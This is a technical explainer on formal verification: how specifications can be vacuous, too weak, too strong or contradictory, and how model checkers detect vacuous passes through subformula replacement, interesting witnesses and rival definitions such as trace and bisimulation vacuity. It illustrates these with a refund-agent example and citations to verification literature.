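# Vacuous and Underspecified Formal Specifications, and How to Detect Them

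## What a formal specification says, and how it can say too little

A formal specification states precisely, in a language with a fixed mathematical meaning, which behaviours of a system are acceptable. Engineers write specifications so that they can prove things about a program or chip design instead of only testing it, since a test covers only one run and a proof covers every input or every possible execution. A verifier is a tool that searches for the proof. It takes the specification and either the program itself or a model (a mathematical description of the system and often of its surroundings), and reports whether the system complies.

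When a system fails verification, many verifiers return a counterexample, an execution that breaks the specification. An engineer can replay it to work out whether the system or the specification is at fault. When a system passes, most model checkers, which are verifiers that search through the states of a model, return only the positive answer, as Kupferman (2006) points out in *Sanity checks in formal verification*. Their output is the same whether the system is right or almost any system would have passed.

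### Specifications as sets

A specification can be thought of as a set of executions. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and define a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set. In the lecture course *Model Checking*, Katoen (2019) writes this as Traces(TS) ⊆ P, where TS is the system and P is the specification.

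A weaker specification allows a larger set of behaviors. A system that passes will still pass if the specification is weakened, and one that fails may start to pass, so anyone who only wants a pass can get one this way. Adding a requirement intersects the old set with a new one, so the set can only shrink or stay the same.

For a function that runs once and returns, each behaviour is a pair of an input and an output. The specification is usually a contract made up of a precondition, which states what the program may assume about its input, and a postcondition, which states what it must guarantee about its output. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the keywords for these are `requires` and `ensures`. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to write Dafny contracts, treats a contract as the set of pairs (x, y) for which Pre(x) implies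 Post(x, y).

A function that returns the largest element of an array might have the postcondition "the result is no smaller than any element". The correct function satisfies this, but so does an output of 100 for the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), a benchmark of postconditions written by language models, has the same function with the other half of the requirement, "the result is an element of the array". That excludes 100 but allows 1, so a function that returns the smallest element passes. When both postconditions are required, 5 is the only acceptable output.

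The missing clause also causes problems for code that calls the function, because verifiers check that code using the function's contract and ignore its body. As Huang and colleagues note, if a caller relies on the result being an element of the array, the verifier cannot prove this from the first postcondition, even though the function does return an element.

### Why "ensures true" always passes

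The weakest postcondition is `true`, which every output satisfies. Verifying a program C against a precondition P and a postcondition Q means proving a Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q}. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) uses a version in which the triple holds if, for every input that satisfies P and on which C terminates, the output satisfies Q. If Q is `true`, the triple holds whatever C does, so a correct sorting routine passes, and so does a routine that always returns the empty list. An always-false precondition has the same effect, because it leaves no input to check.

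Even with `ensures true`, many verifiers still check that the code terminates or that it stays within array bounds. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with the Java verifier OpenJML. Of 33 copies of a small method, each with one deliberate change, about 9% failed verification against the empty contract because OpenJML could not prove a range check in the altered code. These failures were unrelated to what the method returned. A false precondition disables even these checks, because every proof obligation follows from a false assumption.

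A Dafny method without an `ensures` clause gets `ensures true` by default, according to the *Specifications* chapter of the Dafny manual.

Strengthening a precondition weakens the contract, because the contract places no limit on what the program does with the inputs it excludes. Misu and colleagues give an example in which a language model got both the precondition and the postcondition wrong. The method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The precondition admits only characters between 'A' and 'z', which excludes '+' and '~', although the method handles both. The postcondition covers only lowercase input and requires only that the result be some capital letter, so a method that turned 'a' into 'Q' would satisfy it. OpenJML accepted the contract without errors. Repairing it takes a weaker precondition and a stronger postcondition.

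### Rules about what happens over time

Contracts suit functions that return. For a system that keeps running, what matters is often the order of events, and linear temporal logic (LTL) is a common language for that. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G p | p holds now and at every later moment ("always") |
| F p | p holds now or at some later moment ("eventually") |
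| X p | p holds at the next moment |
| p W q | p holds until q does; if q never holds, p holds for ever ("weak until") |

Now take a software agent that pays refunds. In its model the agent starts out idle, and it may stay idle for ever, since no customer has to ask for anything. A big request may come in. Then a person reviews it, the agent pays, and it goes back to being idle:

idle → big request → reviewed → paid → idle

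The company wants no big refund to go out before someone has reviewed it. A first attempt at writing this down might be:

**Rule A:** G(big implies F reviewed)

In words, a review eventually follows every big request. The model satisfies the rule, because the only way on from a big request leads to a review. But imagine another agent that pays at once and gets the review done afterwards, so that its states run idle, big request, paid, reviewed, idle. Rule A holds for that agent as well. The following rule excludes it:

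**Rule B:** G(big implies (not paid W reviewed))

From each big request onwards, no payment may happen until a review does. The second agent breaks this rule at its third state. The original model satisfies both rules, so a model checker reports that both hold. The rules give different results only for the agent the company was worried about, which is not in the model.

Alpern and Schneider's paper explains why Rule A is inadequate. It distinguishes safety properties, where any violation happens at an identifiable point and can't be repaired later, from liveness properties, where the required good thing can always still happen. ("Safety" is a technical term here and covers many properties unrelated to danger.) Rule A is a liveness property, so an agent could pay a thousand refunds without review and not break it, because the reviews could still happen later. Rule B is a safety property, so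 an unreviewed payment violates it as soon as it is made.

An agent that receives a big request and then sits idle forever satisfies Rule B, since it never pays, but breaks Rule A. The two rules allow overlapping sets of behaviors, and neither set contains the other. A company that wants both rules can specify them separately or use the strong until, U, which differs from W only in requiring the second event to happen: G(big implies (not paid U reviewed)). This formula is equivalent to Rule A and Rule B together. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property splits in this way into a safety part and a liveness part.

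Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online catalogue of common temporal rules, lists Rule A under "Response" and Rule B under "Absence", in the variant that applies after one event until another. It also has a pattern named "Precedence", written "S precedes P", which seems to fit "review precedes payment". Filled in, its basic form is (not paid W reviewed), without the G or any mention of a request. That formula forbids payment only until the first review in the agent's lifetime, so every later refund can go out unreviewed.

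Rules A and B together still allow some odd behaviour, such as an agent paying twice after one review or paying without a request. Whether this behaviour is a fault depends on what the company wanted, and the formulas do not contain that information.

### Four different faults

**Vacuous in a given model.** Suppose the refund model is missing the step from idle to big request. The only remaining execution stays idle for ever. Rule A holds, and so does G(big implies X paid), which requires payment immediately after the request. The trigger never occurs, so whatever comes after "implies" doesn't affect the result. This is a vacuous pass, which the next section defines exactly. The mistake is in the model, and restoring the missing step makes Rule A pass for a real reason, with no change to the rule.

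Some formulas are vacuous in every model. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* shows that these inherently vacuous specifications are the ones that have a simpler equivalent. For instance, "F reviewed or X reviewed" is equivalent to "F reviewed", because a review at the next moment is already a review at some moment.

Rule A is **too weak** for the company's purpose because it accepts payment before review. Calling it too weak compares it with intent, meaning what the people who asked for the rule wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. This fault is separate from vacuity. In the full refund model, every part of Rule A matters. Replacing "reviewed" with something that never happens makes the rule fail, and dropping the condition "big" makes it fail on the execution that stays idle for ever. A tool that looks only for vacuous passes would not flag Rule A.

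G(big implies X reviewed) is **too strong** because it requires the review at the very next step. The refund model happens to comply, but an agent that first looks up the customer's order would not, even though the company would have no objection to the lookup. People tend to discover rules that are too strong, because sooner or later a good system fails verification and somebody asks why. A rule that is too weak does not cause such a failure.

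A specification is **contradictory** when no behaviour can satisfy it. For example, "F big and G not big" requires a big request at some point and also no big request ever. If this is a requirement, the verifier will reject every system. It is much worse as an assumption about the customers, because the verifier then checks only executions that satisfy the assumption. There are none, so every rule passes, including Rule B and a rule that the agent must pay every big request without review. The always-false precondition is the same fault in a contract.

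In practice, the first two faults can overlap. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft specification for a programming exercise: return true if an array was sorted and then rotated, and false otherwise. The draft's postcondition was "if the result is true, the array is sorted and rotated". This is too weak, because a program that always returns false satisfies it vacuously. The repair is to replace "if" with "if and only if".

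### "Sound" and "complete" mean opposite things in different papers

Most papers on this subject use the terms "sound" and "complete" rather than "too weak" and "too strong", but they differ on which is which.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark where language models write specifications for programming-contest problems. The paper defines a specification as sound if every input-output pair it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct pair. In one example, the task is to find the leftmost position of 20 in the array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], counting from zero. The correct answer is 1, but a postcondition that only requires the position to hold a 20 also accepts 3, so it is unsound. Feng and colleagues (2026) swap the terms, defining soundness as accepting all intended outputs and completeness as rejecting all unintended ones, so under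 their definitions the same postcondition is incomplete.

In both usages, a sound specification never gives a wrong verdict of a certain kind, but the kind differs. Agarwal and colleagues look at acceptances, so soundness means that no acceptance is wrong. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), which tests whether language models can infer contracts for automatic verification, looks at violations instead. There, every violation of a sound specification points to a real bug, and a sufficiently complete specification produces at least one violation for every buggy program. Because an acceptance is the absence of a violation, what one paper calls soundness the other calls completeness.

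| Source | Term for too weak | Term for too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | unsound | incomplete |
| Wang and colleagues | unsound | incomplete |
| Feng and colleagues | incomplete | unsound |
| Huang and colleagues | incomplete | unsound |
| *Beyond Postconditions* | not sufficiently complete | unsound |
| Misu and colleagues | incomplete | incorrect |

*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* calls a postcondition that is too weak "partial". From here on, this report uses the terms "too weak" and "too strong", even where a paper uses different ones.

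The papers also differ in what they compare a specification with. Agarwal and colleagues compare it with the informal problem statement. Wang and colleagues use a reference contract that they assume is correct. Huang and colleagues use the program's own behaviour, and they state that this does not recover intent missing from the code. A contract that exactly describes a buggy function is therefore sound and complete by their standard.

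## How model checkers detect a vacuous pass

When the refund model lacks its big-request state, Rule A passes because its trigger never occurs. The easiest way to catch this is to check the trigger separately, by having the model checker search for an execution that reaches a state where "big" holds. If it finds none, the pass is not evidence of how the agent handles big requests.

Engineers call this fault antecedent failure, because the antecedent is the part of an implication before "implies". Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, IBM researchers who later worked out a more general theory, credit the term to Beatty and Bryant's *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology* (1994). Beatty and Bryant verified an existing 16-bit processor circuit with a symbolic simulator, a program that runs a circuit on variables instead of particular zeros and ones.

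Engineers still use this check, including on specifications that language models write. Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Verify the Verifier*, planted 564 bugs in four components of OpenTitan, an open-source chip design. Of these, 68 changed behaviour that the existing simulation tests exercised, yet every test passed. For those 68, a language model compared recordings of the passing tests with the chip's documentation and listed apparent contradictions. A further step, also using a language model, turned the list into assertions, short specifications of how a chip's signals should behave. JasperGold, a commercial model checker, then tried to prove each assertion. It also searched for an execution that reaches the assertion's trigger, because a proof alone does not show whether the trigger can occur.

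An assertion counted as catching a bug only if it failed on the altered chip, JasperGold proved it on the original, and its trigger was reachable in the original. The last condition excludes assertions whose triggers can occur only in the altered chip, because they would pass vacuously on the original. By that standard, the assertions caught 41 of the 68 bugs.

### Where checking the trigger falls short

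This check only works on rules that have a trigger. The "Precedence" formula from the pattern catalogue, (not paid W reviewed), forbids payment until the first review and has no trigger. Suppose the engineer forgot the payment state, so her model goes from reviewed straight back to idle. The agent never pays, so the formula holds, and it would still hold if anything else replaced "reviewed". But the formula contains no "implies", so a tool that looks for triggers has nothing to test. Rule A can also be written without "implies", because "big implies F reviewed" means the same as "not big or F reviewed".

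Timing causes a different problem. Consider AG(p implies AX(q implies AX r)). This is a formula of CTL, a temporal logic that puts A ("on every execution from here") or E ("on some execution from here") in front of each temporal operator. It requires that if p holds now and q holds at the next moment, then r holds at the moment after that. Now take a model that goes round three states for ever:

p → (nothing) → q → p → ...

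Both p and q occur, so a search for either one succeeds. But q never comes right after p, so the requirement on r never applies and the formula passes whatever r is.

An engineer can avoid this problem by phrasing the rule differently. SystemVerilog, the language of the OpenTitan assertions, allows a sequence as a trigger, so she can write "p, then q one clock tick later" on the left of a single implication. A search for that sequence finds nothing, which exposes the fault. If she instead nests one implication inside another, as in the CTL formula, a search for the outer trigger p succeeds and the fault stays hidden. This difference is awkward because the two versions mean the same thing.

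### Testing every part of the formula

Beer and colleagues dropped the idea of a trigger. They looked instead at whether each part of a formula makes any difference to the result. They published the method in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997) and expanded it in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001). It rests on two definitions:

- A subformula ψ **affects** a formula φ in a model M if there is some formula ψ′ such that replacing ψ with ψ′ changes whether φ holds in M.
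- A formula φ is **vacuous** in M if it has a subformula that does not affect it in M.

A subformula is any part of a formula that is itself a formula. Rule A, G(big implies F reviewed), has five subformulas: "big", "reviewed", "F reviewed", "big implies F reviewed" and the whole rule. If Rule A holds in a model and at least one of these subformulas does not affect it there, the pass is vacuous.

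In the three-state loop, r does not affect the formula. In the refund model without a payment state, "reviewed" does not affect the Precedence formula. So the definition covers both cases that a search for the trigger misses, as well as ordinary antecedent failure. It also gives the same answer for "big implies F reviewed" as for "not big or F reviewed".

Tools can't apply this definition literally, though, because showing that "reviewed" makes no difference would require trying infinitely many formulas in its place.

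### Why a single replacement is enough

Model checkers solve this problem using polarity, which describes whether loosening one part of a formula makes the whole formula easier or harder to satisfy. In Rule A, "reviewed" has positive polarity because loosening it, for example to "reviewed or refused", can only make the rule easier to satisfy. "Big" has negative polarity. Changing it to "big or small" makes the rule harder to satisfy because more requests now need a review.

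The polarity of a part is positive if it sits under an even number of negations and negative if the number is odd, with the left side of an "implies" counting as one negation. In Rule B, G(big implies (not paid W reviewed)), "big" and "paid" are negative and "reviewed" is positive. The temporal operators do not change the count. If ψ′ holds at every moment when ψ holds, then G ψ′ holds whenever G ψ does, and the same is true of F, X, A and E, and of both sides of W and U.

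If φ holds in M and ψ is a subformula of φ with positive polarity, the model checker replaces ψ with *false*, the hardest formula to satisfy, and checks the result, φ[ψ ← false].

If φ[ψ ← false] fails in M, replacing ψ with *false* changes the truth value, so ψ affects φ. If φ[ψ ← false] holds in M, then φ[ψ ← ψ′] also holds for any other replacement ψ′, because *false* implies ψ′ and ψ has positive polarity. ψ therefore does not affect φ. One run of the model checker covers all the infinitely many replacements. For a part with negative polarity, the same argument works with *true* in place of *false*.

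The altered formula is always at least as strong as the original, φ, so it allows a subset of the executions that φ allows. A vacuous pass therefore means that all the model's executions are in this subset, which a simpler rule describes.

A tool can also test only the minimal subformulas, meaning the ones with no smaller formula inside them, such as "big" and "reviewed". This is enough because if a part doesn't affect the formula, nothing inside it does either. For example, suppose Rule A still holds whatever replaces "F reviewed". Then it holds with "F false" there, which is the result of replacing "reviewed" with *false*, so "reviewed" doesn't affect the rule either. Therefore, if every minimal subformula affects the formula, so does every larger one.

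The reverse does not hold, because a part can matter even though something inside it does not. In the inherently vacuous "F reviewed or X reviewed", the second "reviewed" makes no difference, but replacing the whole expression with *false* still makes the rule fail. A tool has to treat each occurrence of a word separately, because replacing both occurrences of "reviewed" at once would make the rule fail and hide the redundancy. Some other proposed definitions of vacuity do replace all occurrences at once.

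### The algorithm and its cost

Put together, the procedure for a formula φ and a model M is short:

1. Check φ in M. If it fails, report the counterexample and stop.
2. List the minimal subformulas of φ, counting each occurrence separately, and work out the polarity of each.
3. Replace one of them, with *false* if it is positive or *true* if it is negative, and check the new formula in M. Do this for each one in turn, always starting from the original φ.
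4. If a new formula holds, report a vacuous pass and name the part that made no difference. If it fails, keep the counterexample.

This works with an existing model checker, because steps 1 and 3 are ordinary model checking. A formula with n minimal subformulas needs n + 1 runs, so Rule A needs three and Rule B needs four.

Beer and colleagues reduced the computation further by testing only a formula's innermost requirement, such as r in AG(p implies AX(q implies AX r)). The test needs just one extra run, with that requirement replaced. Their practical method covers a fragment of ACTL, the part of CTL that puts only A, never E, in front of its operators.

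*Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1999) removed both restrictions. It tests whether every subformula matters, and it extends the method to CTL*, a logic that allows A, E and the temporal operators in any combination and includes both CTL and LTL. The replacement argument still holds because A and E preserve polarity. Checking for vacuity therefore takes at most about *n* times as much computation as the original check, where *n* is the length of the formula.

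The time a full vacuity check takes depends on the logic, because the check repeats model checking for each part of the formula. The standard algorithm for CTL takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula, so the time for the full vacuity check grows with the square of the formula's length. For LTL, the time for a single check can grow exponentially with the formula's length, and the vacuity check multiplies that by the number of parts. In practice, formulas tend to be short, so the vacuity check adds only a few runs, but models tend to be enormous, so each run can be slow. The extra runs matter little if the first run took a minute, but they can be a problem if it took all night.

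*Timed vacuity* reports that most industrial model checkers now include some form of vacuity detection, and it extends the idea to systems that run in continuous time. Rules for those systems can set deadlines, such as requiring a review within ten minutes of a request, and the extension checks whether the time limits make any difference.

### The refund rules under the check

Rule A has two minimal subformulas. Replacing "reviewed" with *false* gives G(big implies F false). Since "F false" never holds, this simplifies to G(not big), which forbids big requests. Replacing "big" with *true* gives G(true implies F reviewed), or GF reviewed, which requires reviews to keep happening forever.

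Both formulas fail in the full refund model, so Rule A's pass there is not vacuous.

The table shows how the result changes with the model. Rule A itself holds in all four.

| Model | G(not big) | GF reviewed | Result for Rule A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund model | fails | fails | not vacuous |
| Big-request state deleted | holds | fails | vacuous: "reviewed" makes no difference |
| Agent cannot stay idle | fails | holds | vacuous: "big" makes no difference |
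| Agent pays before the review | fails | fails | not vacuous |

With the big-request state deleted, the agent stays idle forever and G(not big) holds, which sets off the alarm. The alarm message contains "reviewed", although the mistake involves "big", and this can confuse someone seeing it for the first time. "Reviewed" makes no difference because big requests never happen. The altered formula, G(not big), is more helpful here than the name of the part because it shows exactly what is odd about the model.

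The engineer still has to work out why there are no big requests. She may have left out a step, as in this case. Her assumptions about the customers may be so restrictive that nobody can ask for a large refund. Or she may have used the wrong label in the rule, writing "large" where the model uses "big".

The third model leaves out waiting, so another big request arrives as soon as the agent finishes a refund. Reviews happen over and over, so the rule would hold even without its condition. A search for the trigger would miss this, because big requests are common in this model. The full check raises an alarm, which is useful if the engineer forgot that customers may stop asking. If the agent really does face an endless stream of requests, the model is correct and she can ignore the alarm. The method of Kupferman and Vardi would raise this alarm, but the method of Beer and colleagues would not,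 because its single extra run for this rule replaces only "reviewed".

### Interesting witnesses

When an altered formula fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is an execution that violates the altered formula. The original formula holds in the model, so it also holds on that execution, and the altered part therefore affects whether the formula holds there. Beer and colleagues call this execution an interesting witness, and the engineer can examine it after the original formula passes.

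For "reviewed" in Rule A, the witness has to break G(not big), so it must contain a big request. In the full refund model it might be:

idle → big request → reviewed → paid → idle

The witness for "big" must violate GF reviewed, and the execution that stays idle forever does. It shows that the agent need not review anything when nobody has asked, which is correct but not very informative. An execution in which the agent handles one big request and then stays idle forever violates both altered formulas, so it can serve as a witness for the whole rule.

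Some rules have no single witness of this kind. Suppose a rule requires the reviewer to eventually approve or refuse, written "F approved or F refused". Replacing "approved" with *false* leaves "F refused", and replacing "refused" with *false* leaves "F approved". An execution that broke both would contain neither an approval nor a refusal, so it would also break the original rule. The engineer therefore needs two witnesses, one where the reviewer approves and one where she refuses.

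Rules that use E can also be harder to demonstrate. For example, AG EF reset requires that a reset is possible from every state the system can reach. No single execution can show this, because a reset may be possible at each moment without ever happening. Kupferman and Vardi study when a single execution can serve as a witness or counterexample for such branching formulas.

### How often the check found problems at IBM

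Beer and colleagues reported that about 20% of formulas were trivially valid in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. They wrote that trivial validity always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. For about 10% of the formulas that passed non-trivially, examining the interesting witness revealed a problem.

At this rate, a batch of 100 formulas would include about 20 trivial passes. If the other 80 all passed properly, engineers would find roughly eight more faults by examining the witnesses. They would miss all of these if they checked only whether each formula passed.

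Both figures come from one company's experience with chip designs in the 1990s. They cover first runs, when the model is new and nobody has yet found the obvious mistakes, so they are not an estimate of how many formulas in a finished specification are vacuous. The 10% also depends on people, because a tool can find a trivial pass by itself, but a person has to read a witness and notice that the behaviour in it is wrong.

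The word "always" needs qualifying too. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites other studies reporting that engineers do not regard every vacuity they find as a problem. Shoham Ben-David is an author of both papers. The definitions may explain part of the difference, since the early IBM method tested one carefully chosen part of each formula, and a tool that tests every part will raise more alarms. The agent that never rests illustrates how some of these alarms could be harmless.

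### A weak rule can pass the check

Rule A passes the vacuity check in the full refund model, even though it allows payment before review. Rule B passes as well. Its three altered versions are:

- G(big implies G not paid), from replacing "reviewed" with *false*. After a big request the agent may never pay.
- G(big implies reviewed), from replacing "paid" with *true*. The review has to be in the same state as the request.
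- G(not paid W reviewed), from replacing "big" with *true*. From every moment on, the agent may not pay until a review happens, and this fails in the payment state itself, where the review is already in the past.

All three fail in the model, so the tool reports that both rules hold non-vacuously. This result would not help an engineer choose between Rule A and Rule B.

Vacuity detection looks for a stronger rule that also holds, but it tries only rules made by replacing a part of the original with *true* or *false*. For Rule A, those are "there are no big requests" and "reviews keep happening for ever". The requirement that the company cared about is a condition on when the agent pays. Rule A does not contain the word "paid", so no such replacement can produce that requirement.

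The check can miss even a specification that allows every execution. One example is G true, whose only minimal subformula is *true*. Replacing *true* with *false* gives G false, which fails on every execution, so *true* affects the formula under the definition and the check raises no alarm. Another is G(paid or not paid). Replacing the first "paid" with *false* gives G(not paid), and replacing the second with *true* gives G paid. Both fail in the refund model, so the check raises no alarm here either. A definition that replaced both occurrences together would catch this rule.

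Interesting witnesses can help, depending on what is in the model. Take the last row of the table, where the agent pays before the review. Rule A holds there, and its witness for "reviewed" would be:

idle → big request → paid → reviewed → idle

Anyone at the company who reads this will see that the money went out too early. Witnesses presumably led IBM's engineers to problems in formulas that had passed properly in the same way. But in the full refund model the agent always waits for the review, so every witness shows the right order, and reading them doesn't reveal that Rule A would accept the wrong one.

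Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, treat vacuity as just one way for a chip assertion written by a language model to be weak. An assertion can also pass non-vacuously but fail to distinguish a correct design from a faulty one. To find such assertions, they insert faults into the design and check whether the assertions still pass.

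Vacuity detection changes the formula and keeps the model fixed, while another method changes the design and keeps the assertions. For example, swapping the "reviewed" and "paid" states in the refund model is enough to expose the problem with Rule A.

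## Rival definitions of vacuity and the false alarms they produce

Kupferman and Vardi's check replaces one occurrence of a word at a time, so it can miss a redundancy that involves two occurrences, as in G(paid or not paid). Repeated words are common. In *Regular Vacuity*, Bustan, Flaisher and colleagues (2005) point to the familiar pattern "whenever p happens q must hold, and p does happen eventually". Shorthand can hide the repetition. "Exactly one of approved and refused" contains each word once, but it stands for "(approved and not refused) or (refused and not approved)", where each word appears once negated and once not.

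The obvious repair is to replace every occurrence of a word together, but then the shortcut with *true* and *false* stops working. Suppose the refund agent has an emergency lock and the engineer writes:

**Lock rule:** G(locked implies X locked)

A specification might require that once the agent is locked, it stays locked. Replacing both occurrences of "locked" with *true* gives a formula that holds in every model, and so does replacing both with *false*. A tool that tried only these two replacements would falsely report the rule as vacuous even in a model where the agent does lock and the rule matters. The tool also has to try replacements that are true at some moments and false at others, and researchers have disagreed about which of those to allow.

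### Formula, structure and trace vacuity

Suppose the engineer also forgot to model the lock in the faulty refund model where the agent only ever sits idle. The lock rule holds in this model. Under the original definition, "locked" makes no difference if the rule holds no matter what formula replaces that word. The agent repeats one state forever, so the future is the same from every moment, and any LTL formula is either always true or always false. The rule therefore holds under every replacement, and the tool raises an alarm.

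Adding a lamp to the model removes the alarm without changing anything about the agent. The lamp switches on and off at random and has no connection to the agent. Replacing "locked" with "lamp on" gives the rule that a lit lamp stays lit, which is false in the new model.

The alarm also disappears, even without the lamp, if engineers add an operator for "at the previous moment" to the logic. They can then write a formula that is true only at the first moment of an execution, and the rule fails when that formula replaces "locked".

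Flaisher's master's thesis from the mid-2000s, *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, sets out a remedy that Armoni and colleagues, several of them at Intel, first published in 2003. They replace every occurrence of the part ψ with a new proposition x, and ask whether the rule holds for every way of making x true or false. In symbols, ψ makes no difference to φ if ∀x φ[ψ ← x] holds in the model. What this means depends on what x ranges over:

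- **Formula vacuity** is the original definition, where x stands for any formula of the logic.
- **Structure vacuity** lets x stand for any set of the model's states. Each time an execution returns to a state, x has the same value as before.
- **Trace vacuity** lets x stand for any set of moments in an execution, so x can be true on the first visit to the idle state and false on the second.

In the idle model, structure vacuity allows x to be only always true or always false. The lock rule holds in both cases, so structure vacuity raises an alarm. Trace vacuity raises none, because it also allows x to be true now and false at the next moment, which breaks the rule. A lamp or a new operator can't change that result, because trace vacuity already covers every possible pattern of true and false.

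Trace vacuity raises fewer alarms than formula or structure vacuity. For LTL, structure vacuity raises the most, and formula vacuity falls in between. Flaisher rejects structure vacuity because a formula can count as vacuous too easily under that definition.

In practice, though, the lock rule should raise an alarm, because the agent never locks and the engineer would want to know. The older check, which replaces one occurrence at a time, does raise it. Replacing only the second "locked" with *false* gives G(not locked), which holds in the model. For G(paid or not paid), by contrast, only a check that replaces both occurrences of "paid" together raises the alarm. Flaisher concludes that a tool needs both checks.

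### Models that behave alike

Trace vacuity was designed for LTL, which describes one execution at a time. In a branching logic such as CTL, a rule can also compare the different futures open to the agent. For example:

AG((AX paid) or (AX not paid))

Under this rule, it must always be settled in advance whether the agent pays next. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) argue in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* that "paid" should never count as irrelevant to such a rule, because the rule is about nothing else.

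To apply trace vacuity here, a tool labels each point in the tree of all possible futures with a truth value for x. In the idle model this tree is a single line, so each point has only one successor. x is therefore either true in all the next states or false in all of them, and the tool raises an alarm because the rule holds under every labelling.

Suppose the engineer then draws the idle state twice, with steps from each copy to both copies. The agent behaves as before, and no CTL formula distinguishes the two models. But each point in the tree now has two successors, and x can be true in one and false in the other. The rule fails under that labelling, so the alarm disappears only because the engineer drew the state twice.

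Gurfinkel and Chechik fix this with **bisimulation vacuity**. Two models are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other, forever, with the same labels on the matching states. Under their definition, a part makes no difference only if the rule holds under every labelling of every model bisimilar to the original. Bisimilar models therefore get the same verdict, and adding an unconnected lamp can't change it. For LTL, the definition coincides with trace vacuity, so it also raises no alarm about the lock rule when both words change together.

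This definition still covers the obvious cases of vacuity. If a rule mentions p only in a statement that is true in every model, p counts as irrelevant everywhere.

When a model is too large to search, engineers often check a smaller, more permissive one instead. Gurfinkel and Chechik prove that, for rules that use A and never E, an alarm in the permissive model is also correct for the original. But the permissive model can also miss a vacuous pass. For example, if it allows a big request that the real agent can never receive, Rule A can be triggered in the permissive model but not in the original, so the check doesn't detect that the rule passes vacuously in the original.

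### What the definitions cost

Bisimulation vacuity is defined over infinitely many models, but for rules that already hold and use only the path quantifier A, one extra run of the model checker is enough to check it. The tool adds a component with two states, one where x is true and one where x is false, and lets it move freely between them. It then replaces the part under test with x and checks the rule. The combined model can reproduce every labelling of every bisimilar model, so a rule of this kind that holds in the combined model holds in all of them.

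Vacuity is much harder to check for rules that use E, as the idle model shows. If x replaces "paid" throughout a CTL formula with no other atomic propositions, the formula holds under every labelling of every bisimilar model only if it is true in all models, because the idle model places no restriction on x. A vacuity check therefore has to decide whether a formula is valid, which is EXPTIME-complete for CTL.

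In some hardware specification languages, including an early version of SystemVerilog's assertions, engineers can express timing only through regular expressions, which are patterns for sequences of events such as "a request, then any number of cycles without an acknowledgement, then an acknowledgement". A sequence has a start and an end, so Bustan and colleagues define regular vacuity, in which the replacement ranges over sets of intervals rather than the sets of moments used in trace vacuity.

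The table gives the proved complexity of each check. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. EXPTIME allows exponential time, EXPSPACE exponential memory, 2EXPTIME doubly exponential time, and NEXPTIME exponential time on a nondeterministic machine. A co-NP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

| Check | Proved complexity |
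|---|---|
| Formula vacuity, repeated part, CTL | co-NP-complete |
| Structure vacuity | co-NP-hard |
| Trace vacuity, LTL | in PSPACE, like LTL model checking |
| Bisimulation vacuity, CTL | EXPTIME-complete |
| Bisimulation vacuity, CTL* | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Bisimulation vacuity, passing rules that use only A | same class as model checking |
| Regular vacuity | in EXPSPACE, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Regular vacuity, each expression with a single polarity | PSPACE-complete |

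Bustan and colleagues found few industrial examples that use the same expression with both polarities, so the last row covers many real specifications. For specifications that do use both, they offer two definitions that take less computation to check, though checking them is also PSPACE-complete. One of these definitions lets a sequence of fixed length vary only among sequences of that length.

Definitions of vacuity that take less computation to check raise more alarms. For example, a rule might require ψ to hold after the events a, b and c occur in the first three cycles, in a model where ψ is false for three cycles and true ever after. The rule would still hold if any other three events replaced a, b and c, so the fixed-length check reports it as vacuous. The general check doesn't, because it also considers shorter sequences, and the rule fails for those because they end while ψ is still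 false.

### When reviews come anyway

Switching among these refinements does not remove the alarm that Rule A, G(big implies F reviewed), sets off when the refund agent can no longer stay idle forever. "Big" makes no difference there, because reviews come anyway. Gurfinkel and Chechik prove that formula, structure and bisimulation vacuity agree when a subformula occurs only once, as "big" does in this rule. Trace vacuity agrees too, because it coincides with bisimulation vacuity for LTL rules like this one.

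The alarm is harmless if the reviews keep coming because requests really do arrive without end. If they keep coming because she forgot to model waiting, other rules may be passing for the same reason. For instance, "The agent pays again and again" would hold in her model, although a real agent with no customers would break it.

The agent itself may also be at fault. It might start a review on a timer, whether or not anyone has asked for money, and the reviewer might look at whatever file is on top of the pile. Rule A would hold, but the reviews would have nothing to do with the requests. Bustan and colleagues give a hardware example of this fault, in which a rule requires an acknowledgement exactly three cycles after each request. A design that keeps the acknowledgement signal on at all times passes, and an engineer could mistake this for accurate timing. In a second example, a grant should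 follow an acknowledged request, but the design ignores acknowledgements and gives the grant right after the request, then never withdraws it.

In both examples the triggers occur, so a search for missing triggers would find nothing. The evidence of vacuity is that the required result happens regardless of the triggers. For the refund agent, the alarm includes the formula GF reviewed, "reviews keep happening forever", and the engineer can ask whether she expected that to be true. I think she should check the model at least once, since a quick look will usually show whether it leaves out waiting.

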